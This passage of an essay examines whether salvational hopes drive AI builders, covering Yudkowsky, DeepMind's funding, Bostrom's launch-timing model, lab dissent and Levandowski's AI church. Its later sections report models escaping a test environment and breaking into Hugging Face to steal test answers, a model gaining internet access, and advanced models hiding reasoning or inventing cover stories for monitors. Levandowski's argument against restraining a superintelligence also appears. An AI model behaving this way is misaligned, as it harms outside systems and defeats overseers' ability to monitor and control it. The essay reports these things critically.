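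Moravec took the danger lightly. He thought antisocial software would sell poorly and companies would soon stop making it. This is a weak argument, because a buyer may not discover a fault until it is too late, and some buyers want software that harms other people. But his confidence came from a belief about markets, which many people hold without any hope of immortality.

### Geraci, TESCREAL and the charge of religion

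Geraci calls these ideas "Apocalyptic AI" because they resemble ancient Jewish and Christian prophecies of the end. In those prophecies, good people suffer in a corrupt world until God defeats evil, sets up a new kingdom and gives glorified bodies to the saved. Moravec and Kurzweil see the body as the problem, because it learns slowly, forgets quickly and dies. They expect technology to overcome these limits soon, and uploaded minds to live in a virtual world with the resurrected dead. Most of these writers reject God, but Kurzweil called his work a "spiritual quest".

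Geraci goes beyond the resemblance and argues that the beliefs result from the West's apocalyptic traditions. His best evidence is a comparison with Japan, where Shinto priests held rituals to welcome the first industrial robots into factories and people accepted robots without expecting them to bring the end of the world. The comparison suggests that religion affects the stories people tell about machines, and it also shows that a country can build robots enthusiastically without an apocalyptic story. Geraci concedes that nobody could have predicted mind uploading by studying ancient Christianity. Blumenberg would have asked him to show how the idea of resurrection passed from Christianity to mind uploading, since anyone who hates death and hopes to undo it will imagine something similar.

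Geraci also acknowledges that the ideas had little effect on daily work. When he visited Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims. In his survey of robotics enthusiasts, 30 per cent had read at least one book of this kind, but he recruited respondents through hobby websites, and they may not have believed what they read. The ideas had more effect in Washington. Congress invited Kurzweil to speak in favour of a nanotechnology bill that became law in 2003, and Geraci credits Kurzweil and other advocates with a doubling of research spending. The predictions also worried legislators, who wrote their concerns about hyperintelligent machines into the same law.

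Transhumanists usually reply that their outlook is philosophical and scientific. More described it in 1990 as a philosophy of life that does without faith, worship or the supernatural. Yudkowsky has argued that transhumanism only applies ordinary humanism consistently: if life and health are good for a child, they do not become bad at some later age. Geraci can still count transhumanism as a religion because he defines religion very broadly, as any attempt to work out what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. Much moral philosophy would also fit that definition. The transhumanists have the stronger case about the word "religion", but this does not show that they lack a salvational motive.

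Science journalist John Horgan made a blunter comparison in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. He described Yudkowsky as a smart person with preposterous beliefs, like Francis Collins, who believes that Jesus rose from the dead. Whether or not that is fair, Collins's record at the genome project shows that we can tell little from such beliefs about how someone handles danger.

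Timnit Gebru and Emile Torres made a wider charge in "The TESCREAL bundle" (2024), arguing that seven movements share people, money and a vision of utopia descended from eugenics. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism here mainly means a recent version promoted by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, not Fedorov's, and rationalism means the online community that grew up around Yudkowsky. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and longtermists give great weight to future generations. Gebru and Torres say this utopian vision leads companies to build systems so general that nobody can test them properly, and they want engineers to build systems with a defined purpose instead.

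The merit of their point about testing does not depend on the movements' history. The claim about people and money is partly right, as DeepMind's origins show. But the bundle includes both people who want to ban superintelligence and people who want to hurry, so belonging to it cannot explain who is careless. Torres has replied that the two camps want the same utopia and disagree mainly about the chance of disaster. Even if that is true, how cautious people are depends heavily on how likely they think disaster is.

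*The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) applies Geraci's pattern to people who warn about AI. In their story, a flawed world faces a time of trial and then possible extinction, unless a few researchers make the godlike machine safe. Thelot commits the genetic fallacy again by concluding that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of old anxieties.

### Yudkowsky's change of mind

In November 1996 Yudkowsky, then 17, told the Extropians' list about some web pages he had written. One of them, he said in *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), offered an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" On the same page he stressed that people could not comprehend minds smarter than their own. He seems not to have seen that these ideas are in tension, since people have no good grounds for trusting a mind they cannot comprehend.

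He did have a safety argument for speed. *The Plan to Singularity*, written a few years later, set a target of 2010 for completing the project, and preferably 2005, because he thought more destructive technologies might otherwise arrive first. But some of what he wrote was reckless. When another member of the list described the singularity as a sea of turmoil in August 1999, Yudkowsky (1999) disagreed in *Re: Singularity?*, and seems to have meant his reply as reassurance. He said that with one worldwide computer network, some open-source AI code and a poorly secured nanotechnology lab, it would all "be over before anyone has time to panic". He added, "Or at least that's the idea."

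In 2000 Yudkowsky and two supporters founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which originally aimed to build a superhuman mind. His later recollections suggest that he had assumed a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover what was right and do it. By the following year he was less sure. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) questioned whether a superhuman mind would benefit the world and proposed a design meant to make it benevolent. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008) dates the real break in his thinking to late 2002, when he looked back at his AI proposals from 1997 and realised what they would have done. The institute later became the first organisation devoted to warning about superintelligence and trying to make it safe.

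Yudkowsky still hoped for an end to death and still wanted a superintelligence eventually, but he now believed that a carelessly built one would probably kill everyone. Because his hope stayed roughly constant while he grew more cautious, it cannot alone explain his earlier haste. It may still have delayed his change of mind, since he took about six years to ask seriously whether the machine would be kind. He had no working AI to give up when he changed his mind, and a founder with investors and a thousand staff would have found the change harder. This account is also his own, given long afterwards.

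Not everyone in the circle followed him. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea*, Ben Goertzel accepted that advanced AI carried risks but said he had not found a clear logical argument for the institute's stronger claim that it would probably end in disaster. Readers of LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky had founded, posted Goertzel's criticism there and debated it. He was treated much better than Enfantin's critics had been, though dissent was easy to tolerate in a community that was mostly writing essays.

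### How DeepMind found its first money

Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and game designer with a doctorate in neuroscience, founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do anything the human brain can do.

Legg connected Hassabis to the transhumanists. He had commented on Yudkowsky's 2008 post about his own folly. *Book Review: The Infinity Machine*, an essay on Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis, recounts that Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference for people interested in these ideas, and introduced him to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky then introduced them to the investor Peter Thiel. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) also reports that Yudkowsky made the introduction, and says Hassabis met Thiel at a party in Thiel's San Francisco house.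 Hassabis had prepared for a year and planned to win Thiel over by talking about chess. LittleSis, a database of powerful people's connections, places the meeting at the conference, which Thiel funded. Wherever the meeting took place, Yudkowsky helped find money for an AGI company despite his own warnings. Thiel's firm invested £1.4 million and became DeepMind's first major investor.

The evidence for these introductions is good, but some accounts embellish the story. They often name Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who later funded AI safety work, alongside Thiel as an original backer of DeepMind. In a correction posted under *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, an investor who is evidently Tallinn said that he missed the first round and later held about 1 per cent of the company.

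It is much harder to show that a hope of salvation prompted the investments. According to a LessWrong review of Mallaby's book, Thiel liked DeepMind in 2010 partly because hardly anyone else would fund such a thing, and by late 2012 he thought it too expensive and too mainstream. An investor expecting the end of death would have had little reason to stop then. Elon Musk invested to get closer to a technology that worried him. The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics* mentions an early investor who described DeepMind's goal as "finding God's algorithm". The phrase may not be religious, since mathematicians also use it for a perfect way to solve a puzzle such as Rubik's Cube.

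The founders also wanted different things. Legg talked about radical life extension, which is a salvational aim. Hassabis wanted above all to use AI for scientific discovery, and hoped it might also cure diseases and end poverty. Suleyman talked to nurses and found that they needed better pagers. Metz and colleagues write that the founders believed they were uniquely placed to protect the world because they understood the risks. That belief could make a builder careful and still give him a reason to enter the race, since someone less careful might win.

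How they sold the company suggests that the concern was real. Hassabis had told employees that staying independent was the best way to keep the technology from becoming dangerous. But large companies were bidding up the price of AI researchers, and he decided he had to sell. He and his co-founders insisted on a ban on military use and an independent board to oversee any AGI. Facebook offered the founders more money but refused those terms, and Google bought DeepMind for $650 million. The board met at Musk's rocket company in August 2015. The *Book Review* essay says that the board no longer exists and that DeepMind now sells military technology to the government. The founders lost their safeguards because Google owned the company. Musk, unhappy that Google had control, helped found OpenAI in 2015.

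Hassabis still uses some of the old vocabulary. At an event reported by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he said people would look back and see that they had been standing "in the foothills of the singularity". He also warned of a race to the bottom among AI companies and called for regulation.

### When a large reward justifies a gamble

A promise of very long life could make people reckless, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose someone has R years left without superintelligence, will live L years if it goes well, and will die at once if it goes badly. If they must launch it now or never, launching raises their life expectancy when (1 − p)L > R, where p is the chance of disaster, or equivalently when p < 1 − R/L. This is the earlier rule about gains and losses, with a gain of L − R years and a loss of R.

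Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes R to be 40 years, roughly the average for people now alive. He sets L at 1,400 years, the average lifespan if people kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. The limit is then 97 per cent. If success only doubled the remaining 40 years, the limit would be 50 per cent, but Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. As L grows, the limit approaches 100 per cent, so a person who expects success to let them live almost for ever should accept almost any risk.

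The answer changes if it is possible to wait. Suppose a year's delay would reduce the chance of disaster from p to q, but the person has a chance m of dying that year. Leaving aside the value of the year itself, waiting is better when (1 − m)(1 − q)L is greater than (1 − p)L. L, the number of years the person hopes for, cancels out, so waiting is better if it cuts the risk by more than about (1 − p) × m. With a 20 per cent chance of disaster and a 1 per cent chance of dying that year, the cut has to be more than about 0.8 percentage points. Reducing the risk from 20 to 19 per cent would therefore justify the delay, whether the person hoped for 1,400 years or a million.

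The year spent waiting also has value, which matters less when the reward is larger. Counting that year lowers the required cut by about 0.07 percentage points if L is 1,400 years, and by almost nothing if L is a million years. A larger reward therefore weakens the case for waiting, but only slightly, and the effect soon reaches a limit.

Bostrom's fuller model lets the risk shrink by a fixed proportion each year. It is best to launch once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and r is the continuous rate at which the risk shrinks. With his death rates of 1 in 40 and 1 in 1,400, the formula gives these delays:

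| Risk today | Risk shrinks by 5% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year | By 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 8.8 years | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 18.0 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

A long delay is unnecessary if the risk falls very quickly, and can be pointless if it falls very slowly. For a 50 per cent risk that shrinks by 10 per cent a year, the delay would fall only from 9.4 years to 9.1 if success brought a million years of life instead of 1,400.

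The death rate matters far more. At a 20 per cent risk, someone with a 0.1 per cent chance of dying each year should wait a year if doing so cuts the risk by just 0.08 percentage points, while someone with a 10 per cent chance should wait only if it cuts the risk by about 8 or 9 points. Bostrom accepts that old, sick or poor people have more reason to want an early launch than young, comfortable people. An ageing founder who hurries may therefore be judging his own interests correctly while risking the lives of much younger people.

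### Bostrom in 2003 and 2026

Bostrom has reached quite different conclusions about speed. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), he argued that advanced technology could let an enormous number of people live in space, so every second of delay loses a vast number of possible lives. He nevertheless concluded that safety mattered much more than speed, because a delay would lose only a tiny fraction of a future that could last billions of years. By his estimate, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

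In the 2026 paper he counts only people who are already alive. They cannot wait ten million years, and about 170,000 of them die every day. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. The change comes mainly from whose lives he counts, and he had already noted in the 2003 paper that counting only existing people gives more weight to speed. He has not withdrawn the older argument. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that he left out the interests of future people, which would matter to an overall judgement.

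Even the 2026 paper recommends some caution. Bostrom thinks safety research would advance fastest in the first months after AGI exists, because researchers could then study the actual system. He therefore favours moving quickly until that point and then pausing before full deployment, often for months or a few years, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one version of the model, researchers test the system repeatedly as they make it safer, launching sooner if it passes and later if it fails. He adds that the tests are useful only if the people in charge will let the results change their decision, which a biased builder would fail to do. He also lists ways a pause could go wrong, such as driving the work into secret military programmes or becoming permanent.

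In *Full Speed Ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calls the position Bostrom defends "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He was 58 when he wrote this, and feared that AI would kill him before he reached 65. The model has a more basic weakness, because it takes the chance of disaster as given. A hopeful builder who estimates the risk at 5 per cent when it is really 50 per cent will get a bad answer, even though the formula is sound.

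The moral disagreement remains even when everyone has accurate estimates. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, was surprised to find that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. People who care mainly about their own survival should accept a higher risk, which would reflect different values rather than bias. Better safety techniques might therefore only lead them to launch sooner.

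A very large reward can outweigh caution when the choice is now or never. Yudkowsky saw the choice this way in the years when he expected other technologies to destroy the world first. If waiting is possible, a builder who wants to hurry needs a reason besides the size of the reward.

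## Mission, recruitment and dissent in the frontier labs

The frontier labs keep building systems that some of their own staff think could kill everyone, and their leaders usually justify this by pointing to competitors. Some leaders also use religious language, sometimes as business advice and sometimes to express sincere hope. Several of the most quoted examples are second-hand.

### What lab leaders have said

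In his 2013 post *Successful people*, written two years before he helped found OpenAI, Altman repeated a saying he had heard from Qi Lu, a technology executive. It ranked people who create companies below those who create countries, and put the creators of religions at the top. Altman added that the best founders are on a mission to create "something closer to a religion" and find that forming a company is the easiest way to do it. Blaze Media, which gives the post's date, quotes a software engineer who thought it "fully explains OpenAI's vibe". But Altman was writing about start-ups in general and did not mention AI, so the post is evidence of how he thought founders inspire people, not of what he expected AI to do. In a more recent post about criticism of the AI industry, he wrote that technological progress could make the future "unbelievably good, for your family and mine". That is a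 very large hope, but an optimist could share it without being religious.

The stories about Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and former chief scientist, sound much more like religion, but they come from colleagues. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in November 2023 that he had led staff in chanting "Feel the AGI!" at a holiday party and, at a leadership retreat, had burned a wooden effigy representing an AI working against human interests. Fortune (2025), drawing on Hao's book *Empire of AI*, adds that in 2023 he told his team they would "definitely" build a bunker before releasing AGI. He expected governments to want the technology so badly that its inventors would need protection, and he assured his colleagues that entering it would be optional. He may have been half joking. Even if he meant all of it, the effigy and the bunker suggest that he took the danger seriously.

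Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has criticised this way of talking. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay about the good that AI might do, he objected to AI leaders who see themselves as "a prophet leading their people to salvation" and said he thought it dangerous to view practical goals in religious terms. In January 2026 he complained that many warnings about AI had used language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction", though SiliconANGLE (2026) also quotes him calling the arrival of powerful AI a "rite of passage". He told the New York Times columnist Douthat, in *Anthropic's Chief on A.I.*, that the difference between good and bad outcomes might be as small as eating or not eating "a particular fruit from a tree in a garden". These are figures of speech, and they are weaker evidence of his motives than his plain statements.

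The 2024 essay suggested that AI might help to double the human lifespan. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, predicted cures for most major diseases within five to ten years and said he felt the urgency personally. His father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he had survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. Any medical researcher might have this motive, and it falls well short of a promise to abolish death.

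Some of the sharpest criticism of religious talk has come from competitors. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, told the New York Times in April 2024 that "the whole AGI rhetoric is about creating God". The Christian Post's *What are tech moguls saying about AI, AGI and 'creating God'* quotes him as concluding that, as a strong atheist, he did not believe in AGI. This is a poor argument, because atheism has no bearing on whether a machine could match human abilities. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said in a June 2024 interview that he was put off by people in the industry who seemed to think they were creating God, and a year later he set up a unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs.

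Disliking religious language also doesn't indicate caution. In February 2026 Mensch said warnings about extreme risks were often "distraction tactics", according to *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence*. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a religious fantasy has little reason to take precautions against it. Sutskever and Amodei expected far more from AI than Mensch did and worried far more about it.

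### Why people join

Altman called the comparison between a company and a religion "a cliché worth repeating" in a set of tips that Innovate LI's *Sam Altman is, no surprise, focused and intense* reproduced. He argued that people do great work only if they connect their daily tasks with a higher purpose.

At Anthropic, that purpose has long included preventing a disaster. When the journalist Kevin Roose visited in 2023, he found that "dread was a dominant theme". In a passage that Willison (2023) reproduced, Roose compared himself to a food writer whose hosts in the kitchen would only talk about food poisoning. Anthropic's mission seems to have attracted many people who feared the dangers of AI. They built AI despite their fear, and people who were even more afraid may never have applied.

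Money also influences where researchers work. In June 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and that none of his best people had accepted. Within weeks several prominent OpenAI researchers had moved to Meta, including Shengjia Zhao, who became chief scientist of its superintelligence unit. Researchers who refused such offers presumably cared about something besides pay, though they may have expected their OpenAI shares to be worth more. Those who accepted may also have wanted more computing power or a better job.

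Many people in the field also had scientific reasons for entering it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls that he trained as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would become the most effective way to speed up medical research. Sutskever was already famous among researchers for his part in AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system that changed the field.

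These motives are hard to separate because they often favour the same choice. Fortune points out that Anthropic's research on making models follow human intentions and understanding how they produce their answers is also useful to its business customers. An employee who joins to make AI safe may therefore also help to sell it, and get rich as a result. Motives are clearer when people have to give something up, and most of the recorded cases of this are resignations.

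### Dissent at OpenAI

Amodei ran research at OpenAI until the end of 2020, when he left with several colleagues who shared his doubts about its direction. They founded Anthropic in 2021. OpenAI itself began partly because Musk distrusted Google, whose co-founder Larry Page seemed untroubled by the idea of machines succeeding humanity. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and also founded a lab, Safe Superintelligence.

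Bazard lost his church when he broke with Enfantin, but a leading AI researcher who falls out with a lab can raise the money to start another. The best-known researchers therefore risk much less by dissenting. Three disputes about safety or control have each produced a new competitor this way, which probably made the race faster.

OpenAI's board gave only vague reasons for dismissing Altman on 17 November 2023, and outsiders, including Andreessen and Musk, began asking what had frightened Sutskever into supporting the decision (Fortune, 2023). Later reporting suggests the reasons were less dramatic. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, which summarises an article by Hao, says that Altman had seemed to be trying to bypass safety procedures to save time. The board had already found that he "had not been forthcoming" about several matters, including a breach of the rules for approving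 new models. Sutskever told three board members that he did not think Altman should "have the finger on the button for AGI".

The staff took Altman's side. More than 500 of them, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had signed a letter calling for his return when Fortune (2023) reported on it, and nearly everyone at the company eventually signed. The signatories accused the board of failing to produce evidence and of being willing to destroy the company. Many were also waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Sutskever said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal, and Altman was back in charge within five days.

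This episode counts against the simplest version of the bias claim. Sutskever's colleagues described him as the most fervent believer in AGI among OpenAI's leaders, yet he tried to remove its chief executive, partly over safety. Loyalty, money and the board's failure to explain itself are enough to account for why he failed.

Sutskever left in May 2024 and said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI safely. But Jan Leike, who had led a team with him on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned the same week and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He was objecting to commercial priorities rather than to religious hopes among his colleagues. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left shortly before, said he had lost confidence in the company, according to Fortune (2024).

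Kokotajlo had also refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that month that departing employees had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Those shares made up most of Kokotajlo's family's wealth. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, and that he was embarrassed by the clause and had not known about it. The company dropped the terms and released former staff from them. While they lasted, the terms gave people who knew about the risks a strong financial reason to keep quiet. A company that cared only about its reputation could easily have written the same clause.

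### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the AI industry. He had spent about three years training models, first at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports him as saying that OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake for civilisation. He said Anthropic's staff understood the danger well but raced to get there first because they believed no rival would act as responsibly as they would.

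Coxon resigned two months before he would have received his first Anthropic shares, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). That makes it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety but feared it would under pressure. He also said that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped to justify pushing ahead. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) summarises a WIRED interview in which he called Anthropic "far and away the most responsible player" of the two companies. He remained enthusiastic about what AI could do for biology and medicine.

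Two of Coxon's former colleagues agreed with him in public and stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, also quotes Hubinger's view that the company was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, said that more senior employees were generally more worried. He said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

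Anthropic told WIRED that it had always acknowledged both the benefits and the dangers of AI. It also argued for legally enforceable ways for competing companies to coordinate. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that neither company immediately answered questions about the resignation.

Unlike members of Aum, or even of Enfantin's inner circle, senior employees could say that their employer had no plan for its most serious problem without leaving their jobs. But being allowed to speak did not necessarily give them influence over decisions, since one more warning may change very little if everyone already accepts that the danger is real.

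### Building on while calling for a slower pace

The largest protest by lab staff came six weeks before Coxon resigned. In "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were especially worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand them. By early August there were 1,324 signatories, according to Willison (2026), including Amodei, Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) also lists Shengjia Zhao of Meta and Anca Dragan, the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind.

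The open letter from frontier lab employees asked for the means to slow AI development later. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi stresses that the signatories did not ask anyone to slow down immediately, so a company's leaders could sign without giving up much. Still, people biased against caution would probably not ask a government to create ways to slow their own industry.

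An incident that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July had shaken them. Two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training. OpenAI also shut down the unreleased model that had taken part.

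On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. Ten days later it began training a new model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, then its best public model. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it also stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It then cut frontier training off from the live internet.

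These pauses were real and must have been expensive. Like NASA after the Apollo fire, OpenAI changed its conduct after an accident had exposed the danger. But NASA waited more than twenty months before it put a crew in orbit, while OpenAI's longest pause with known dates lasted two weeks and covered only part of its training. Anthropic has become less cautious in one respect. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) notes that the company removed a pledge to halt development of its models if it could not control their risks.

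In a September essay, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. He had long argued that Anthropic could show others how to build carefully and still succeed, but he had become convinced that safety work needed time to catch up with the models' abilities. Altman and Musk both responded favourably. Karpf (2026) criticises the essay in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observing that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He doubts that the industry should police itself. The leader would benefit from rules that kept everyone in their current positions, but that cannot explain why Altman and Musk, who were behind, welcomed the idea. They may have hoped to catch up or wanted to look responsible.

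In his second essay, in November, Amodei proposed laws that would require frontier labs to undergo risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block dangerous training. A lab would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposed a general pause. He rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers can change the odds by how they train and test their models. This is a fair criticism of any calculation that takes the risk as given, and it also implies that developers are responsible for the odds they accept.

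By late November Pachocki had proposed industry-wide limits on AI development. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that Altman called the proposal the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then backed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with labs raising each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web, the two said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. If they meant it, they were willing to give up the promised future altogether, though so far the statement has not required them to give up anything.

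Mills also spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. They said both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers told Mills they feared executives would choose profit over safety, and several said their leaders had lost touch with how serious the risks were. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, that it might hold back even at a cost, and that it had already delayed training a recent model to improve security.

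The hope that AI will solve the problem of controlling AI comes closer to faith than any other belief in this record. Nolan reports that both companies are counting on more powerful models to work out how to make future ones safe. Pachocki defended this idea in September but also warned against a race to self-improving systems. The plan has some basis, since these models already do useful research. But Mills's sources said that the most advanced ones sometimes hide their reasoning or invent a cover story for the people monitoring them. Researchers would have trouble checking safety work from such a model, and a company that used the work unchecked would be trusting a possibly deceptive model to protect people from AI.

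### "Better us than someone else"

Amodei wrote in September that if Anthropic did not build AI, people would either lose its benefits or see it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". Coxon heard colleagues make a similar argument about OpenAI. The reasoning is based on competition, though it can sound like the creed of a chosen people.

Suppose somebody will certainly build superintelligence. If a careful lab stays out, a rival will build it with a chance *r* of disaster. If the lab joins, it wins the race with probability *w*, and its own chance of disaster is *p*. The added competition also makes the rival hurry, which raises the rival's chance of disaster by *d*. Joining lowers the overall chance of disaster when *wp* + (1 − *w*)(*r* + *d*) < *r*. If *p* is less than *r*, this is equivalent to *w* > *d*/(*r* + *d* − *p*).

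If the rival's risk is 20 per cent, the lab's own risk is 10 per cent and the race adds 5 percentage points to the rival's, the lab needs more than a one-in-three chance of winning to justify racing. If racing raises the lab's own risk to 15 per cent, it needs a better than even chance. The value of success does not appear in the formula, because everyone would enjoy it whichever lab built the machine safely. A person who expects immortality and a person who expects a modest rise in income should therefore make the same choice if they agree about the risks. Amodei's worry about authoritarian governments adds a political reason to race, since it matters to him who controls the result, but this reason is no more religious than reducing the risk.

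The labs' situation is often called a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that everyone slowed down. The signatories of the July statement described their position similarly, saying that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Governments have added to that pressure. In September, President Trump told reporters in remarks about China that "whoever wins with AI wins," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

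The estimates can still be biased. A lab will find it easy to believe that its rivals are reckless, that it is more careful than they are, and that its own entry does not make them hurry. Anthropic has some outside support for the second belief. Gonzales reports that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, gave it a C+ for safety in the summer of 2026, the highest grade of any company it assessed, and gave OpenAI a C. But both got a D+ for handling threats to human existence, so the difference between them may be too small to justify much of a race.

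The argument was also weaker when the first labs used it. In 2010 DeepMind's founders already thought they were uniquely placed to protect the world, but they could not cite a close race, and their success helped start one. This belief preceded the competition that now seems to justify it. It might have come from a salvational motive, but ambitious founders with no thought of salvation often feel the same way.

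The labs' response to a proposal for leaving the race would be better evidence of their motives. Coxon suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI begin by agreeing to restrict AI systems that improve themselves, with international agreements to follow. A lab that builds AI only because its rivals do should accept such a deal if it can check that the others are complying. If it refused, it would need another reason to continue, such as profit, a belief that the danger is small, or a hope too urgent to postpone.

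## Way of the Future and the advocates of a machine successor

Most leaders of frontier labs say they want people to stay in control of advanced AI, but a few engineers and researchers would prefer that a machine eventually take over. Anthony Levandowski, who helped start Google's self-driving car project, registered a church to prepare for this.

### A church on paper

Levandowski founded Way of the Future in California in 2015. According to state filings quoted by Solon (2017) in *The Guardian*, its mission was to "develop and promote the realization of a Godhead based on artificial intelligence" and to better society by worshipping it.

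He explained the doctrine to Harris (2017) in an interview for *Wired*. He said people would have no better word than god for something a billion times more intelligent than the cleverest human. He expected control of the planet to pass from humans to machines, an event he called the Transition. He hoped it would be peaceful and that the machine would remember who had helped it. Humans might then live like pets rather than livestock. The church would pay for research, supply the machine with training data, and make the public less afraid of it.

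Levandowski also argued against caution, because he thought a superintelligence would be too strong to restrain and that trying might make it hostile once it was in charge. He compared it to a difficult child, whom a sensible parent would encourage and correct but not lock up. This is a prediction about how machines will behave, and someone who does not hope for salvation could believe it too. It is also a poor reason to hurry, because attempts at restraint cannot provoke a machine that does not exist yet.

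Way of the Future was officially a church in that the US tax authorities granted it a church's tax exemption in August 2017. Epstein, in *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, calls it "an official AI-worshipping religion", but there is little sign that anyone worshipped. Harris found that it had no activities, income or spending in 2015 or 2016. For 2017 it hoped to raise $41,500, including $1,500 in membership fees. It budgeted $32,500 for rent and utilities, though the only address it gave was the office of Levandowski's lawyer.

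The by-laws made Levandowski "dean" until he died or resigned, and nobody could remove him. Enfantin had claimed similar authority over the Saint-Simonians, but Levandowski had hardly anyone to lead. Of the four advisers he named, two played down their involvement when Harris contacted them. Lior Ron, listed in the filings as chief financial officer, said he was surprised to find his name there. A university friend said he had thought the "robot church" was a joke or a marketing scheme and had let Levandowski use his name.

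Levandowski began closing the church in June 2020, and it dissolved at the end of that year. It gave all its money, $175,172, to the legal defence fund of the NAACP, the American civil rights organisation, according to a TechCrunch report excerpted by Slashdot. Its tax filings had shown exactly the same balance in 2017, so it seems to have raised and spent almost nothing after that. Axios' *Anthony Levandowski's Church of AI has shut down* (2021) still suggested that the church might be an early sign of how AI could change people's view of the world.

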